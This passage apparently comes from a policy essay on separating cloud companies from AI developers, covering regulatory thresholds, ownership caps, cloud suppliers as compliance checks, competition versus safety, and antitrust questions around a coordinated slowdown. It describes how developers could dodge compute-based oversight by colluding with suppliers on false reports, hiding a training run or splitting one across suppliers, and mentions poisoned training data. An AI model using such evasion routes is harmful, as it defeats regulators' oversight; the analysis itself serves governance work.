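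**Tested capability.** A law could instead cover any model that, for example, gives a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. This measures the danger directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers could stay below the threshold by not looking for the danger. Tests of single models can also miss dangerous combinations. In one of their examples, a developer has a powerful AI agent without secret information about pathogens and a weaker model that has it. Outside testers would help with the incentive not to look, but someone must first decide which developers they should test.

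Ramzanali sets no minimum size because the cloud market lacks small competitors, but that reason doesn't apply to AI models. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier and therefore saw less need for competition policy there. A separation rule without a threshold would cover thousands of companies that nobody depends on, although it would also remove any incentive to stay small to avoid the rule.

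### Four companies compared

The table applies these triggers to two real companies and two invented ones. The small developer in the third column is worth $800 million, has $20 million in annual revenue, and used $150 million in cloud credits to train a general model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The company in the last column is worth $80 million and has $5 million in revenue. Its model took 10²³ operations to train and designs viruses for gene therapy, but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

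| Trigger | Google, a hyperscaler with its own model | Anthropic, a large independent developer | Small developer funded by cloud credits | Small company with a dangerous specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $1bn or more | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Revenue above $500m | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Over $1bn a year on AI research | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dominant market share | Yes in search, no in the cloud | Possibly in business use, no in chatbots | No | No |
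| At least 10²⁵ training operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| More than 10²⁶ training operations | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | No | No |
| Dangerous capability in tests | Probably | Yes, for its Mythos models | Unknown until someone tests it | Yes, if someone tests it |
| No threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither the measures of size nor training compute would catch the company in the last column. But separation would not reduce the risk from its model, because the company has only one business and no competitor depends on it. The model needs a safety test and good security. A law could require tests of any model built for certain fields, such as virus design, whatever it cost to train.

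Google is the opposite case, because it would have a reason to favour Gemini in search even if the model were completely harmless. Ownership limits should therefore depend mainly on market power, and safety duties mainly on capability. A single threshold for both would either break up companies that pose no threat to competition or leave some dangerous models unchecked. Research spending could determine which developers of general-purpose models have to submit to tests in the first place.

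Rules are harder to set for the developer with cloud credits. A ban on investing in developers would formally bind its cloud supplier, but the developer would lose the investment. Lawmakers could let cloud companies invest in small developers and lower the maximum stake as the developers grew. They might allow a stake of 20% in a developer worth up to $1 billion, 11% above that, and only a few percent once it was worth $100 billion.

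Much of the reduction would happen without a forced sale. When a developer raises money by issuing new shares, the old owners' percentages shrink. If a cloud company starts with 20% and the developer sells a fifth of itself to other investors in each of three funding rounds, the stake falls to

20% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 10%

A sliding limit also gives an investor less reason to keep a promising developer small, because there is no threshold at which the investor would suddenly lose everything.

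### Can a cloud company check its own partner?

One safety argument for separation is that the supplier can act as a check on the developer. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that compute suppliers should help enforce AI rules, much as banks have to watch for money laundering. Suppliers would protect models from theft, keep records of their largest customers, verify what those customers did, and cut them off if they broke the rules. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told officials to make cloud companies report foreign customers that trained very large models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

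A supplier can probably tell from its billing and hardware records whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much compute the customer has used. It can't see what data went into the model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless it has access to the customer's code and data.

Heim and colleagues warn that a supplier with close financial ties to a developer has "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggest more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and limits on the closest partnerships, possibly through antitrust law.

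Selling the shares would remove only part of that temptation. Suppose a developer wants to hide a training run that would raise its value by $20 billion and bring its supplier $10 billion in sales at a 30% margin. A supplier that owned 14.6% of the developer would gain about $2.9 billion on its shares and $3 billion in profit on the sales. After selling the shares, it would still gain the $3 billion by staying silent. The regulator would therefore need to inspect the suppliers as well, which Heim and colleagues also recommend.

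Separation could even remove the check by an outside supplier if a developer builds its own data centres, since Ramzanali's bill does not cover private ones. Heim and colleagues would extend the reporting duties to private data centres, but the developer would then be checking itself, as Google would today.

Developers that use several cloud suppliers create a different gap. If a company spread 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations evenly over three suppliers, each would see 4 × 10²⁵, and none would notice that the total had passed 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues suggest that suppliers share enough information to spot this without exposing customers' secrets. Anthropic already buys compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the problem exists without separation rules. But a rule that made developers less dependent on one supplier would probably make it more common.

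### Would more competition make AI more dangerous?

Vipra and Korinek fear that competition could push developers to do too little safety research and to build dangerous capabilities sooner. Separation doesn't automatically add competitors, since an independent Gemini company would still be one developer. But fairer access to compute could help newcomers reach the frontier over time.

The number of developers matters because each of them can make a mistake. If each has a probability p of causing a serious accident in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident among n developers is

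1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer carries a risk of 2%, the total risk is 5.9% with three developers and 11.4% with six. If separation doubled the number of developers, each would have to roughly halve its own risk to keep the total the same. These percentages are invented, and real risks aren't independent, because developers copy one another's methods and feel the same pressure to hurry.

Separated developers might be more careful. Vipra and Korinek suggest that Google's and Microsoft's investments may have led Anthropic and OpenAI to give safety less priority. But a pension fund that bought those shares would also want a return. It might care less than Google about selling cloud services, but just as much about beating competitors to market.

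Fewer developers are also easier to supervise, and one careful leader could give society more time to prepare. But a few very profitable companies can afford larger models, so they may reach dangerous capabilities sooner. They also have more influence over the government that is meant to supervise them. If most of the economy relies on one model, a single flaw, such as one introduced by harmful text that someone planted in the training data, can cause failures in many industries at once.

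Separating an AI developer from its parent company could raise or lower its safety budget. Google, for example, can pay for safety research out of advertising profits, which an independent Gemini company wouldn't have. But those profits also pay for the bigger models that make the research necessary. With less money, managers might cut either the research or the models, and there is little evidence on which they would cut first.

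A higher risk of theft is a more definite drawback. Google can now keep Gemini's weights in its own data centres. If it had to sell Gemini, the new company would have to store them with at least one outside supplier and perhaps several, which would give thieves more employees and systems to target. A minimum security standard for suppliers of frontier developers would reduce this risk. But small cloud companies might be unable to afford to meet it, which would leave developers dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft again.

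Separation would prevent one owner from controlling the computers, a leading model and the search engine through which people get much of their information. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI could one day do any cognitive work, whoever controlled it would have enormous political as well as economic power. But separation wouldn't stop an independent developer from using its models to build better ones until it had a monopoly, a danger that Korinek and Vipra also describe. Their remedies include publishing more research and giving outsiders quick access to the best models.

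Those remedies show why safety and competition policy need to work together. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek wanted governments to keep the market open to newcomers and hold developers to high safety standards, as they do with public utilities. In their 2024 paper they were more pessimistic, warning that attempts to increase competition "may squarely collide" with safety regulation. They concluded that competition will have to give way if AI becomes seriously dangerous.

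That seems right for a duty to publish weights or methods, which would help criminals as well as new companies. It is much less convincing for the sale of a minority stake, which spreads no dangerous knowledge and creates no new developer. Such a sale would probably have little effect on safety, so lawmakers can judge it mainly by its effect on competition.

### Asking permission to slow down

Developers who worry about a race could agree to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI employee Leo Gao, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

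In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, but both would be better off if neither did. Suppose two developers would each earn $3 billion if both slowed down and $2 billion if both raced. If only one raced, it would earn $4 billion and the other $1 billion. Each earns $1 billion more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn $2 billion each. With a binding agreement to slow down, they would each earn $3 billion. Companies that fix prices face much the same choice, which is why agreements between competitors are suspect under antitrust law.

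In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause with outside verification, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one. In September, Dario Amodei wrote that the government could help by mediating and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for an exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

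On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes this as a potential harm to paying subscribers. Stan points out that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. The court will have to decide whether the companies agreed to slow down or only discussed safety.

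Law360 reports that AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and that the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their position from competitors (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and for antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

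The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown would let today's leaders spend less and stay ahead. But a selfish motive doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea. The two requests Ferguson finds hard to reconcile are also consistent if the companies expect Congress to take years to regulate.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One expert mentioned the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a Supreme Court case about professional engineers. The engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that low prices led to unsafe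 buildings, but the Court rejected that argument.

Some joint safety work may already be legal. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing legal routes give companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. An article in Lawfare proposes legal protection for safety collaboration, perhaps modelled on the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

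Such protection makes sense when a company warns a competitor about a dangerous flaw, but an agreement to delay every new model by six months would affect customers far more. If a delay is necessary, it would be better for the government to order it, for instance by requiring approval before release. The companies would then not need to agree among themselves, and a newcomer could challenge the order in court.

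Exempting OpenAI and Anthropic would be riskier because they share an investor, Microsoft, that gains if they compete less. Congress could limit any exemption to companies without shared investors, or at least keep those investors out of the talks.

### Developers outside the rules

An American law can't break up a Chinese company, so Alibaba could go on both running a large cloud business and developing the Qwen models. Congress could make separation a condition of selling services in the United States, but that wouldn't affect Qwen models whose weights anyone can download.

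Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes Chinese laboratories as only months behind American ones, partly because they train their models on American models' answers. It criticizes American companies for not working together to stop this. A three-month American pause would halve a six-month lead if Chinese laboratories kept up their pace, but those that learn from American models would probably slow down too, because they would have fewer new ones to learn from.

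How separation would affect the American lead depends on what lawmakers separate. Splitting Google would lose more of the savings from integration than making Amazon sell its Anthropic shares, so it would be more likely to slow American development. Still, DeepSeek's success suggests that a developer can compete without belonging to a cloud company.

Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that large technology companies were already using the race with China as a lobbying argument. The argument may still be right, but companies that make it should have to show how much a particular rule would slow them down.

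Chinese models also weaken part of the case for regulating American developers. An application company that gets poor service from OpenAI can switch to a free Chinese model, and many software developers already use one. But free models don't help an American developer that has to rent chips from a competitor.

Foreign competition is a bigger problem for safety rules than for ownership rules. Heim and colleagues think that checks by cloud companies will work only if many countries adopt them, because developers could otherwise train models where oversight is weaker. Moving abroad would do much less to help a developer avoid an ownership ban, because Amazon would still be an American company and Congress could forbid it to own shares in a developer wherever that developer trained its models.
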